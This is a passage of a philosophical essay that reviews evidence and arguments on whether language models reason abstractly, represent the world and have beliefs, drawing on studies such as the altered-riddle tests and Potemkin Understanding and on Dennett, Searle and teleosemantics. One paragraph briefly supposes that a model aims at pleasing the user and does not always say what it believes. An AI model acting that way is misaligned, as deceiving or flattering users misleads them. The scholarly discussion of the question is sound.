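Lewis and Mitchell also used grids of numbers with a gap to fill. In one, the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, so the answer is 6. GPT-4 solved 81% of the original grids and people solved 72%. When the blank could be anywhere in the grid, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 48% and people's rose slightly to 77%. GPT-4 could locate the blank, so it had not misread the layout. But when the blank is at the end, a model can answer by continuing the text, as it learned to do in pre-training. Replacing the digits with other symbols hardly affected GPT-4's accuracy, which counts against the idea that it had merely memorised sequences of digits.

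In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the shuffled alphabets test more than analogy. A solver also has to locate letters in an unfamiliar list, and language models are known to be bad at counting items in lists. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same kind of puzzle and let it write and run code. It used the code to look up the positions of letters, worked out the rest itself, and did about as well as people. Without code, it did significantly worse than people. They compared this to testing small children, who may fail a task because they don't follow the instructions, even if they have the ability it is meant to measure.

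GPT-4 also followed a valid but less abstract rule in 46% of its mistakes, and people did so in 39% of theirs in an earlier experiment by Lewis and Mitchell. For example, a solver might conclude from the first puzzle that the last letter always becomes e and answer i j k e, which is a poor analogy but not a random answer.

Their reply shows that GPT-4 could solve these puzzles under some conditions, but not that trouble with counting had caused its earlier failures. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only an answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length, which may have helped by itself. The version with code also attempted only 120 puzzles. And Lewis and Mitchell had checked that their models could usually name the next letter in a made-up alphabet, which is the only lookup that the puzzle in the table requires. But a model that can do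 a step when asked for it separately may still fail to use it in a longer calculation that it has no room to write out.

All of these models date from before 2025, so their results should be treated as historical. Some newer results are mixed. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that Claude 3 matched people on string puzzles that drew on the meanings of words, while two other models did worse. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gave small open models puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. After two worked examples, they could usually replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Replacing the first letter with the one before it was much harder, and one model, Gemma, got that letter right only 24% of the time. This is probably because people write the alphabet forwards, though people also find it harder to recite backwards.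 Results from models this small can't establish what the largest ones can do.

### Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the problem persisted after GPT-4. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 30 well-known riddles with a few words changed in each to remove the trick. One of the original riddles asks how a cowboy could arrive in a town on Friday, spend three days there and still leave on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which can be explained by simply counting the days.

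| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People and models did almost equally well overall, at 66% and 68%, so the averages alone don't show the difference between them. Nine out of ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

Fascendini and colleagues then gave each model the first 40% of the original riddles and asked it to continue them word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is what one would expect if models were retrieving answers. It is stronger evidence of retrieval than the drop in accuracy, since the altered riddles might have been harder for some other reason.

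The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because Fascendini and colleagues left out answers from participants who already knew the riddle but could hardly do the same for the models. Someone who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might also answer without thinking that the horse is called Friday. The models also answered without the extended reasoning that their developers recommend for hard problems. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles literally, so a transformer can avoid the mistake even when it answers at once.

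Familiar content influences people's reasoning too. People often accept invalid arguments because they believe the conclusion, such as the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. Replacing "roses" with "dogs" makes the flaw obvious. Psychologists call this a content effect. Another occurs in the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, but most people overlook the 7. If the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, they readily see that they should check what a sixteen-year-old is drinking.

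In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues gave language models logic problems. Millière and Buckner report that the models, much like people, did better when the logically correct answer was also believable and worse when logic and believability conflicted. The models' confidence was also lower on the problems that took people longest.

So a system can have some grasp of a logical rule even when content interferes with how it applies the rule. If content effects proved that a reasoner had no abstract rules, people would have none either. Critics can answer that the amount of interference matters, since people handled shuffled alphabets and moved blanks almost as well as the originals, and GPT-4 did not. But this difference would show only that models abstract less reliably, not that they cannot abstract. Some experiments on the internal workings of models support the weaker claim. They suggest that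 a model sometimes has a general procedure for syllogisms, but that what it has learned about the world overrides it.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams can test people's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. For example, a student who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find the mistake by asking for a definition and perhaps an example. The paper argues that nobody has shown that language models also misunderstand concepts in only a few ways.

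They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that says, for any example or definition $x$, whether it is correct. Let $f^*$ be the right interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions $S$ that no human being could answer correctly without understanding the concept. A model has potemkin understanding, after the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great, if

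$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \text{ in } S, \quad \text{but } f \neq f^*$$

This is a practical form of Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus. No child takes "plus" to mean quus, so a teacher can ignore that possibility after a page of correct sums. A machine's mistakes might not follow a familiar pattern. Ross's argument needed only the possibility of a rival function, but Mancoridis and colleagues looked for cases where a model's answers actually diverge.

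"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models had to define each concept, recognise examples of it, write their own, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. They defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks, and misclassified about 27% of the examples, where guessing would have misclassified half. (The paper reports the classification result as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that 1 equals guessing.) In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a line that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't.

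Some of these errors could have causes other than misunderstanding. Rhyme depends on sound, and a model that receives text as tokens has no direct access to sound, though this would not explain failures in game theory. A more general problem is that no group of people took the same test. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme example is convincing. But their examples of psychological biases came from Reddit, and some people who can define the sunk cost fallacy may not be able to spot it in a rambling post. They did check whether giving a correct definition was too easy a test of understanding by also requiring several correct classifications, but this improved later performance only a little.

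In another experiment, each model produced an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, while o3-mini, a model trained to write out its reasoning, did so in under 2%. The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* points out that reasoning models are generally more coherent on this measure, which suggests that training can remove much of the inconsistency.

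The reasoning models did no better on a second automatic test, in which a model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also graded answers that it had made slightly wrong on purpose. o3-mini's grades were wrong about a third of the time, and GPT-4o's about a quarter. Mancoridis and colleagues call their result a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model that understood the concept would have given the right answer and the right grade. This seems too strong, because a teacher who understands fractions can still overlook a planted error. Psychologists distinguish competence from performance so that they don't have to count every slip as a missing concept. The errors would show misunderstanding only if they persisted when the model had time to check its work, or formed a pattern that revealed some other rule.

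### Retrieval and reasoning

A model may also perform well on a test of abstract reasoning without being competent at abstraction. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models come close to human accuracy, and sometimes exceed it, on text versions of ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles, but examines whether they use the intended concepts. Mitchell's concern, as she told Quanta Magazine for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), is that people can trust a model in new circumstances only if it reaches right answers for the right reasons.

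Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, hypothesizes that the models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer is more like muttering to jog one's memory than a record of a line of thought. Writing it makes the model more likely to find and stitch together fragments of reasoning from its training. In support, Quanta Magazine cites an experiment on open reasoning models in which between 30% and 60% of the written steps had hardly any effect on the answer. This is good evidence against reading the steps as a faithful record, but weaker evidence that the model follows no general procedure, because the procedure might operate in the network's layers without appearing in the text.

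Another reply is that a system may learn to reason by imitation. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that models are evidence that reasoning can be learned by copying successful reasoners, and that many human expectations rest on experience rather than careful inference. People learn long division largely by copying. But a pupil who has learned it can divide numbers unlike any in the textbook, so the question remains how far a model's imitation extends to unfamiliar problems.

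In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blamed a quirk of training in older models and told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. His company makes those models, and he offered no new experiment, though he said it would be interesting to revisit the results. The scientists Quanta interviewed, including critics, accepted that failures found in small open models may not carry over to the best commercial ones.

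Kambhampati doesn't deny that models have solved new and difficult problems in mathematics. But if approximate retrieval can explain any success, however unlike the training text the problem is, then no test could distinguish it from abstraction. To remain empirical, the retrieval explanation has to predict that a model will do worse as a problem becomes rarer in its training text, even when the rule and the number of steps stay the same. GPT-4's results with shuffled alphabets fit that prediction, as do the results on altered riddles, at least for models that answer immediately. A fair test of the newest reasoning models would give them the same altered problems, with time to work and code to do the counting.

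## The case that use and structure are enough for meaning and concepts

Someone who thinks a model's states are about nothing would not be satisfied even if the model solved every altered riddle. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists reply that human thoughts get their meaning from how they connect with one another and how people use them, and that a trained network's states can have meaning the same way.

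### Concepts as places in a network

Bender and Koller denied that their octopus could learn meaning, because it had never encountered the things the islanders' words stand for. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that many meaningful words stand for nothing anyone could encounter. Nobody can point at justice, for example. People understand what an aphid-sized accordion or a perpetual motion machine would be, although the first does not exist and the second is impossible. They can also reason about the King of San Francisco and infer that he would probably live in the Presidio.

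Piantadosi and Hill favour conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning is its place in a network of inferences and associations with other concepts. For example, a postage stamp is roughly whatever people pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered, so the concept depends on the concepts of paying, letters and delivery. Most people picture a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps of glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. When credit cards changed what counts as paying, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Similarly, the equation $f = ma$ relates force, mass and acceleration to one another without defining each separately, and people can use it with only the vaguest idea of what mass ultimately is.

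If this is right, text is a good source of meaning, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Learners can sometimes infer what shaped their data, even when the data doesn't include it. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, often arranges a protein's parts correctly around a zinc ion, although it has never received data about zinc ions. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can tell from a model's architecture or training data whether it has meanings, and that one has to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

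In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe an experiment of roughly this kind. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3, which had been trained only on text, a few grids of 0s, each containing a single 1 and labeled with a word for the 1's direction. After examples of only north and east, GPT-3 could also correctly label south and west. Connecting some direction words to positions was enough to connect the others, as one would expect if the model had already learned how the directions relate.

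Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that a whole language could have meaning without reference, and their examples don't show it. The phrase "aphid-sized accordion" refers to nothing, but it may get its meaning from "aphid" and "accordion," which do refer. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of conceptual role that matters for some concepts and not others. On their view, the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. People similarly lacked part of the concept of water before chemists discovered its composition, but the word already meant something.

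### Holism, truth and Block's doubt

If a concept's meaning is its place in a network, a change anywhere in the network could change every meaning in it. Suppose two people disagree about whether a stamp has to be stuck to an envelope. They connect "stamp" to other concepts slightly differently, so their concepts of a stamp differ slightly, and strictly speaking they aren't disagreeing about the same thing. Millière and Buckner list this holism among the theory's well-known problems.

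Its defenders can answer that people understand each other if their concepts have similar, not identical, roles. But to judge whether two networks are similar, one has to know which concepts correspond, and the theory identifies concepts only by their roles. This difficulty may not be fatal. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which researchers used the overall pattern of the word vectors in two languages to align them, without being told which words had the same meaning. The alignment was good enough to translate between the languages.

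Truth is harder to explain, because whether a belief about Lima is true depends on Lima, and the relations among someone's concepts don't obviously determine that the belief is about Lima. One structure can fit two different subjects, as noughts and crosses and its numerical twin show. A richer network fits fewer things, and the network behind everything people write might fit only the actual world. But Putnam argued that two words can have exactly the same conceptual role and still refer to different things. He imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, "water" would have had the same role in their thinking as in ours but referred to a different liquid. So reference probably also depends on something outside the network, such as the history that connects a word to a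 particular liquid.

Ned Block, whose 1986 version of the theory was influential, questioned whether conceptual role is content or only determines it, as a recipe determines a cake's taste without being that taste. In his version, a concept's role also included its connections to sensory input and bodily action. Millière and Buckner point out that a language model has neither senses nor a body in any straightforward way.

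Critics also ask whether the correlations a model learns amount to inferential roles. In ordinary text, "bachelor" appears with both "unmarried" and "party", but only the connection with "unmarried" is part of what the word means. A person who understands "bachelor" will stop applying it to a man after learning that he has married, but not after learning that he hates parties. Researchers could test whether a model treats the two connections differently. A critic may add that a person *ought* to draw the inference about marriage, and makes a mistake if she doesn't, whereas a model merely draws it or fails to. Conceptual role theory has no obvious way to explain this "ought".

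### When an internal state represents something

Philosophers who want a natural explanation of correctness often start with internal states instead of words. Millière and Buckner report that these philosophers largely agree on two conditions for a state to represent something. The information condition is that the state carries reliable information about what it represents. The use condition is that the system relies on this information, so that changing the state would change the system's behaviour in an intelligible way.

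One thing can carry information about another even if the two are only indirectly connected. Goldstein and Levinstein use the philosopher Dennis Stampe's example of a barometer. A fall in air pressure moves the needle and also brings on a storm, so the needle carries information about the storm, although neither causes the other. Cats are also indirectly connected to a language model, since they affect what people write about cats, and this text affects the model's states.

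A state could meet both conditions and still never be wrong if, like the frog's state, it simply meant whatever caused it. So it also needs a function, something it is supposed to carry information about. Teleosemantic theories derive this function from a history of selection, through either evolution or learning.

Millière and Buckner, drawing on a proposal by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, explain how researchers could apply these conditions to a language model. Their example is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. To test the information condition, researchers record the model's activations (the numbers its units produce) as it processes many sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural. They then train a probe, a small classifier,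 to tell singular from plural using only those activations. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry the information.

A model might encode whether a subject is singular or plural without using that information. To test the use condition, researchers erase the information from the model's activations, leave the rest as intact as they can, and see whether the model's verbs stop agreeing with its subjects. Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that agreement became less accurate.

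Now suppose the model reads "The key to the cabinets" and wrongly continues with "are". It may have represented the subject as plural, or it may have represented it correctly and gone wrong at a later step. The same methods can help to tell these apart:

| What the probe reads | What happens when researchers set the state to "singular" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | The model writes "is" | The model misrepresented the subject |
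| Plural | The model still writes "are" | Something else also drives the choice of verb |
| Singular | The state is already "singular" | Something went wrong in later processing |

Millière and Buckner count a plural reading, followed by a successful correction, as good though not conclusive evidence of misrepresentation.

The test assumes that we already know the state's function. If that function were to track the nearest noun, the state would have correctly registered "cabinets" as plural. Training gives a reason to reject that description, because a model that always followed the nearest noun would be penalised whenever that noun wasn't the subject. But whether a subject is singular or plural is a fact about a sentence, so a sceptic can accept that language models represent sentences and still deny that they represent objects such as keys.

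### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, final version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a language model's states can be about things outside language. They adapted the name from Harnad's symbol grounding problem because language models compute with vectors instead of symbols. They found five uses of "grounding" in the literature: connecting a representation to sensory or motor states, to other words, to what speakers have established between them, to a store of knowledge, or to the thing it represents. They call the last of these referential grounding and argue that it is the kind Harnad's problem is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

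Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state is referentially grounded only if it carries information about something in the world and was selected because it does. They think text meets the first requirement because people who live in the world wrote it. People also rely on long causal chains for some of what they know, such as what they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books.

The requirement about selection is harder to meet. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin for the worry that predicting the next token is the wrong sort of task to give a state the function of tracking the world. For example, many people have written that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds, although goldfish can remember things for months. A model learning to predict such text does better if it continues with "three seconds" than with the truth. So pre-training seems to select states that track what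 people write about goldfish rather than what goldfish are like.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model could track the world as a means of predicting text. It might predict a physics textbook better, for example, if its states tracked how physical things behave. Teleosemantics allows this. Evolution selected the frog's fly detector only as a means of feeding the frog, but the detector's states are still about flies. The reply works best where text follows the facts closely. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively make a similar point about board games, where a record of legal moves depends on the positions on the board. Researchers have found states that track the board in a small model trained on the game Othello. The reply works less well for topics such as goldfish, where text follows the facts less closely.

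Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on post-training, in which developers adjust a model to meet standards such as factual accuracy. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. Suppose one internal state makes a model more likely to say that goldfish remember for months, and another makes it more likely to say "three seconds". If training for accuracy strengthens the first state, which leads to the true answer, and weakens the second, the first persists because it carries information about goldfish. On a teleosemantic view, carrying this information becomes the state's function, and the state misrepresents goldfish if it later occurs when the facts are different.

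One difficulty for this proposal is that the people who rate answers can reward only what they believe or find convincing. If they believe the myth about goldfish, their ratings will favour it. An opponent can therefore say that the state's function is to track what raters approve of. The history of training may fit this description as well as it fits the proposal's, just as the dog's evolutionary history fitted more than one description in Putnam's example about meat. Developers can reduce the problem by checking answers against something other than opinion. For example, if they train a model to write software, they can run each program, which works or fails whatever anyone thinks of it. But this helps more with states about programs than with states about goldfish.

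Surviving post-training is also not enough to show that a state persisted because of the information it carries. Post-training starts from a network that pre-training has already formed, and some states may persist only because nothing disturbed them. Researchers would need evidence that training would have weakened the state if it hadn't carried that information. A general description of how developers train models can't provide this evidence for any particular state.

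In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's Brains Blog summary of their paper, Wojciech Kryszak asked what distinguishes a language model from a simple controller, such as one that regulates a machine's temperature, since people tune both and judge whether both succeed. A defender of teleosemantics could accept that a suitably selected controller has states with very simple content. Human involvement in the selection also does not imply that the content is only derived. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for herding, but a sheepdog's perception of a sheep is about the sheep whether or not a shepherd interprets it.

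In the other comment, Wolfgang Stegemann went further than Searle and argued that no causal relations, however complex, constitute intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière start from theories that explain content in terms of causes and selection, so their proposal gives someone who rejects all such theories no new reason to accept one.

Teleosemantics also has a strange consequence. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate would behave just as he did, but it would have no history of selection, so on this theory its states would be about nothing. The same would be true of a perfect copy of a language model that came into existence by chance. Buckner has proposed a forward-looking theory, on which a state represents whatever the system's own error-correction tends to make it a better indicator of. This suits animals,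 which keep learning, but developers usually fix a chatbot's weights before people use it, so any later correction has to take place within a conversation.

So post-training could plausibly give some of a model's states the function of tracking the world, but this has to be shown for particular states. The argument will also persuade only people who already accept teleosemantics. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that such states would give a model a mind, consciousness or an understanding of language. They suggest that the states might have "alien" content. A model could track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward without dividing things up as human concepts do.

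### From representation to belief and desire

Goldstein and Levinstein survey the main naturalistic theories of representation and draw five conditions from them. A system's states should carry information about the world, affect its behaviour, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from selection. They argue that language models meet all five, though some of their evidence comes from small models trained on games or artificial tasks. They also report results that count against this, for example that models that learn "A is B" sometimes fail to learn "B is A". They admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree, but argue that language models meet them to a higher degree.

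The survey sets aside theories on which representation is basic or depends on conscious experience. Anyone who believes that all original intentionality comes from consciousness could therefore accept Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence and still reject their conclusion.

Believing or wanting something also takes more than representing the world. A belief that the bakery is open explains why someone walks there only if she also wants something from it. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask whether models have stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence inconclusive. Agents that write software provide some of the best evidence for such dispositions, because they break a goal into parts, test their work and revise their plans when something fails. But users set these agents' goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that the agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones.

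Slightly rewording a request can also make a model behave very differently, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess while another wants to write a good poem. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and that a model doesn't always say what it believes. This second reply needs independent evidence of the model's beliefs, because otherwise any inconsistency could be explained away as a lie. Goldstein and Levinstein expect research on models' internal states to provide this evidence more readily than observations of behaviour.

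### How one idea can stand for every triangle

A system could represent particular triangles without having any general idea of a triangle. The empiricist philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, who believed all ideas come from experience, struggled to explain how people acquire general ones. John Locke wrote in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral, scalene nor right-angled, but "all and none of these at once".

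In 1710, George Berkeley answered that he could form no such idea and doubted that anyone else could. He thought the idea of one particular triangle could stand for all the others. Suppose a geometer draws a right-angled triangle and proves that its angles add up to 180 degrees without ever mentioning the right angle. The proof therefore holds for every triangle.

David Hume agreed with Berkeley in 1739 and tried to explain how one idea can stand for many. Someone who hears the word "triangle" may picture an equilateral one, but habit makes her ready to think of others. If someone claims that the three angles of a triangle are always equal, she thinks of scalene triangles and sees that the claim is false. Hume couldn't explain how the mind finds the right examples at the right moment, and attributed it to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

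Cameron Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) proposes that deep neural networks for recognising images show how abstraction could work. Two photographs of a chair from different angles may differ more, pixel by pixel, than a photograph of a chair and one of a table. The network's layers gradually transform the images until those of the same kind of thing have similar representations, despite differences in position, angle and lighting. Buckner calls this transformational abstraction.

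In the convolutional networks he discusses, each layer applies small filters all over the image, such as one that responds to vertical edges. The network then keeps only the strongest response in each small area. If a filter's responses at four neighbouring points are 0, 0, 9 and 1, the network passes on the 9. If the edge moves slightly and the responses become 0, 9, 1 and 0, it still passes on the 9. Later layers combine edges into corners and corners into shapes, and each stage tolerates more variation. A broad triangle and a narrower one can therefore produce similar lists of numbers.

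On this account, Locke's general idea need not be contradictory, because the network's final representation can leave out a triangle's proportions without depicting a triangle that has none. The account also suggests how the mind might find Hume's examples, since their representations would be close together after the transformations.

Buckner was writing about image networks, and a language model has no filters for edges, but something similar may happen with text. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same internal features became active for a concept whether the text was in English, French or Chinese.

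Buckner's account explains how a system can form a general category from instances, and a follower of Aquinas could accept this much. Aquinas thought animals can respond to kinds of things through bodily powers alone, as a sheep does when it flees from a wolf. His follower could say that the network produces only a very refined image, which is still a particular thing in matter. The network also tolerates only a certain amount of variation, whereas the concept of a triangle applies to every triangle, however thin. The network's final list of numbers would also lack determinate content, by Ross's argument.

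Pasnau's objection to Aquinas answers part of this, because a particular state might still represent something universal. Buckner's mechanism doesn't explain how a concept could apply to every triangle without exception, but Berkeley's example suggests how an empiricist might. The geometer's diagram is a particular triangle, probably drawn with crooked lines. Her conclusion covers all triangles because of how she uses the diagram, since no step in the proof depends on its peculiarities. A machine that reasoned the same way would be using a particular representation to stand for all triangles, which is all Berkeley thought a geometer does. A follower of Aquinas would reply that the geometer also understands why her steps hold for every triangle, and that a machine could carry out the same steps without understanding this.

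## The case for judging thought by what a system does

To find out whether a pupil understands a geometrical proof, a teacher asks questions, such as which step would fail for a four-sided figure. If the answers are good enough, the teacher concludes that the pupil understands, without knowing what went on in the pupil's head. Some philosophers think we should judge machines' understanding the same way.

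### From Turing's game to Dennett's stance

Alan Turing proposed a test of this kind in 1950, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and suggested asking instead how well a machine could do at this game. He considered the objection that only the machine could know whether it was thinking. He replied that the same is true of other people, and that we get by with "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

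Turing offered a test for thinking without a theory of what it is. Daniel Dennett later supplied a theory of belief, based on three ways of predicting what something will do. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) applies them to language models. From the physical stance, one calculates what will happen from the laws of physics, which is hopeless in practice for a network with billions of weights. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. On this assumption, one can predict that a chatbot will give a suitable reply, but not what the reply will be. From the intentional stance, one works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and needs, and predicts that it will act rationally. Someone playing chess against a computer takes this stance when she wonders whether it wants her bishop. Dennett held that any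 system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really has beliefs.

Frankish tried the intentional stance on ChatGPT 3.5. After it generated the statement that the novelist Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, he asked it whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go to see the town where Balzac, her favourite author, got married. The answers were all consistent with Balzac having married in Berdychiv. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted them without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married there.

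One could also say that the model only believed the *sentence* "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" was a good one to use in replies. Frankish suspects that both descriptions would predict the same answers, and that an interpretationist would then see no real difference between them. Searle would see this as a reason to reject interpretationism, since he wanted to know whether the model's states are about Balzac or only about words.

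Interpretationism differs from plain behaviourism, which defines each mental state as a disposition to behave in a certain way. Believing that it will rain might be a disposition to carry an umbrella, but someone who expects rain but likes getting wet will leave hers at home. A person's behaviour depends on all her beliefs and desires, so interpretationists ascribe them together. Dennett added that one should not ascribe beliefs where the other stances predict just as well, or make the beliefs more specific than the predictions require. A thermostat can't tell rooms from anything else, so it has no beliefs about rooms. Dennett thought that the patterns an interpreter finds exist whether or not anybody notices them.

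### Whether people have original intentionality

Searle would say that a successful prediction shows only that it is useful to treat the machine as if it had beliefs. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), Dennett replied that people have no original intentionality either.

Dennett began with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. A coin of the right size and weight puts the machine into a certain state, which means that it has received a quarter. Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama to accept a local coin that is physically just like a quarter. The same state now means that the machine has received the local coin, and it makes a mistake if it accepts a quarter, even though nothing inside it has changed. Dennett thought that what a frog's or a person's states mean also depends on what those states are for, and that natural selection determines their meaning only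 as far as it determines function.

He then imagined someone who wants to live to see the twenty-fifth century. She has herself frozen in a capsule and builds a robot to look after it for four hundred years. She can't foresee every danger, so the robot must find its own energy, form its own plans and perhaps bargain with other robots. Anyone who thinks artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that all the robot's goals derive from hers. But biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe organisms as survival machines for their genes. By the same reasoning, people's intentionality derives from natural selection, and people have no kind of intentionality that machines lack.

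This argument has a gap. A map gets its meaning from people who already have thoughts, whereas natural selection has no thoughts to pass on. One could therefore conclude that aboutness begins with organisms, which is roughly what "original" meant. Dennett would answer that defenders of original intentionality wanted more than this, because natural selection leaves no fact about exactly what a state means beyond the best interpretation of its function. Feser and Ross would agree that selection can't fix exact meanings, and would conclude that it didn't produce human thought by itself. So Dennett's argument will mainly persuade people who already believe that selection alone produced human thought. It gives them good reason to think that being built for another's purposes doesn't rule out having meaning of one's own, but it doesn't show that any particular machine has such meaning.

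### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) apply the behavioural approach to current models in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they observe that we infer other people's understanding from how they behave, converse and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates, and they think it should count equally for machines.

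Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, where Chen and colleagues work, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which a Turing test requires. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields and competent creative work. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues argue that the best models have reached the first two, and that it would be unfair to demand the third, perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual human meets such standards.

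For the first tier, they could cite a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Each judge talked to a person and a machine at once and had to decide which was human, so judges chose the model more often than the real person. The researchers had told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, and it did much worse without that instruction.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that such tests are easy to game. Eugene Goostman, an earlier chatbot, reportedly passed one by using conversational tricks on gullible judges. They also describe a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident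 verdicts.

This is good evidence that matching answers can come from different processes, but weaker evidence that one of those processes isn't intelligent. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they hadn't seen before. They reasonably point out that the pigeons had not shown flexible reasoning by doing this, but few people would infer that pigeons have no minds.

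Chen and colleagues also answer the objection that models don't understand because they have no model of the world. In their view, having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. A language model can predict, for instance, what would happen to a glass dropped on a tiled floor or on a pillow. As Ali Hasan remarks in the discussion at Daily Nous, this view conflicts with the Chinese Room argument, which they don't address. Searle's man in the room could answer questions about falling glasses in perfect Chinese without understanding it. A reader who agrees with Searle will say that Chen and colleagues have changed what "understanding" means.

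They respond to the point that language models lack a body by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without being any less intelligent. They add that people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it spoke to them by radio. Hawking's case shows that intelligence doesn't depend on being able to move, but the grounding problem isn't about movement, and Hawking had learned his words as a child who could see and walk. A defender of language models would do better to argue, as Grindrod does, that a model's words can refer to things because people have dealt with those things.

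Text also leaves things out. In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a contributor notes that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges often have reasons they never write down, and a model trained on their written decisions can't easily learn those. This limits what a model knows about judging, but a model that doesn't know judges' unwritten reasons could still have thoughts about judges.

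*Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply on a philosophy blog, questions whether human-level intelligence is a single thing to measure. It describes such intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in *Nature* could be yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues grant that there is no sharp threshold, but think clear cases are enough, since people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

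### The lookup table

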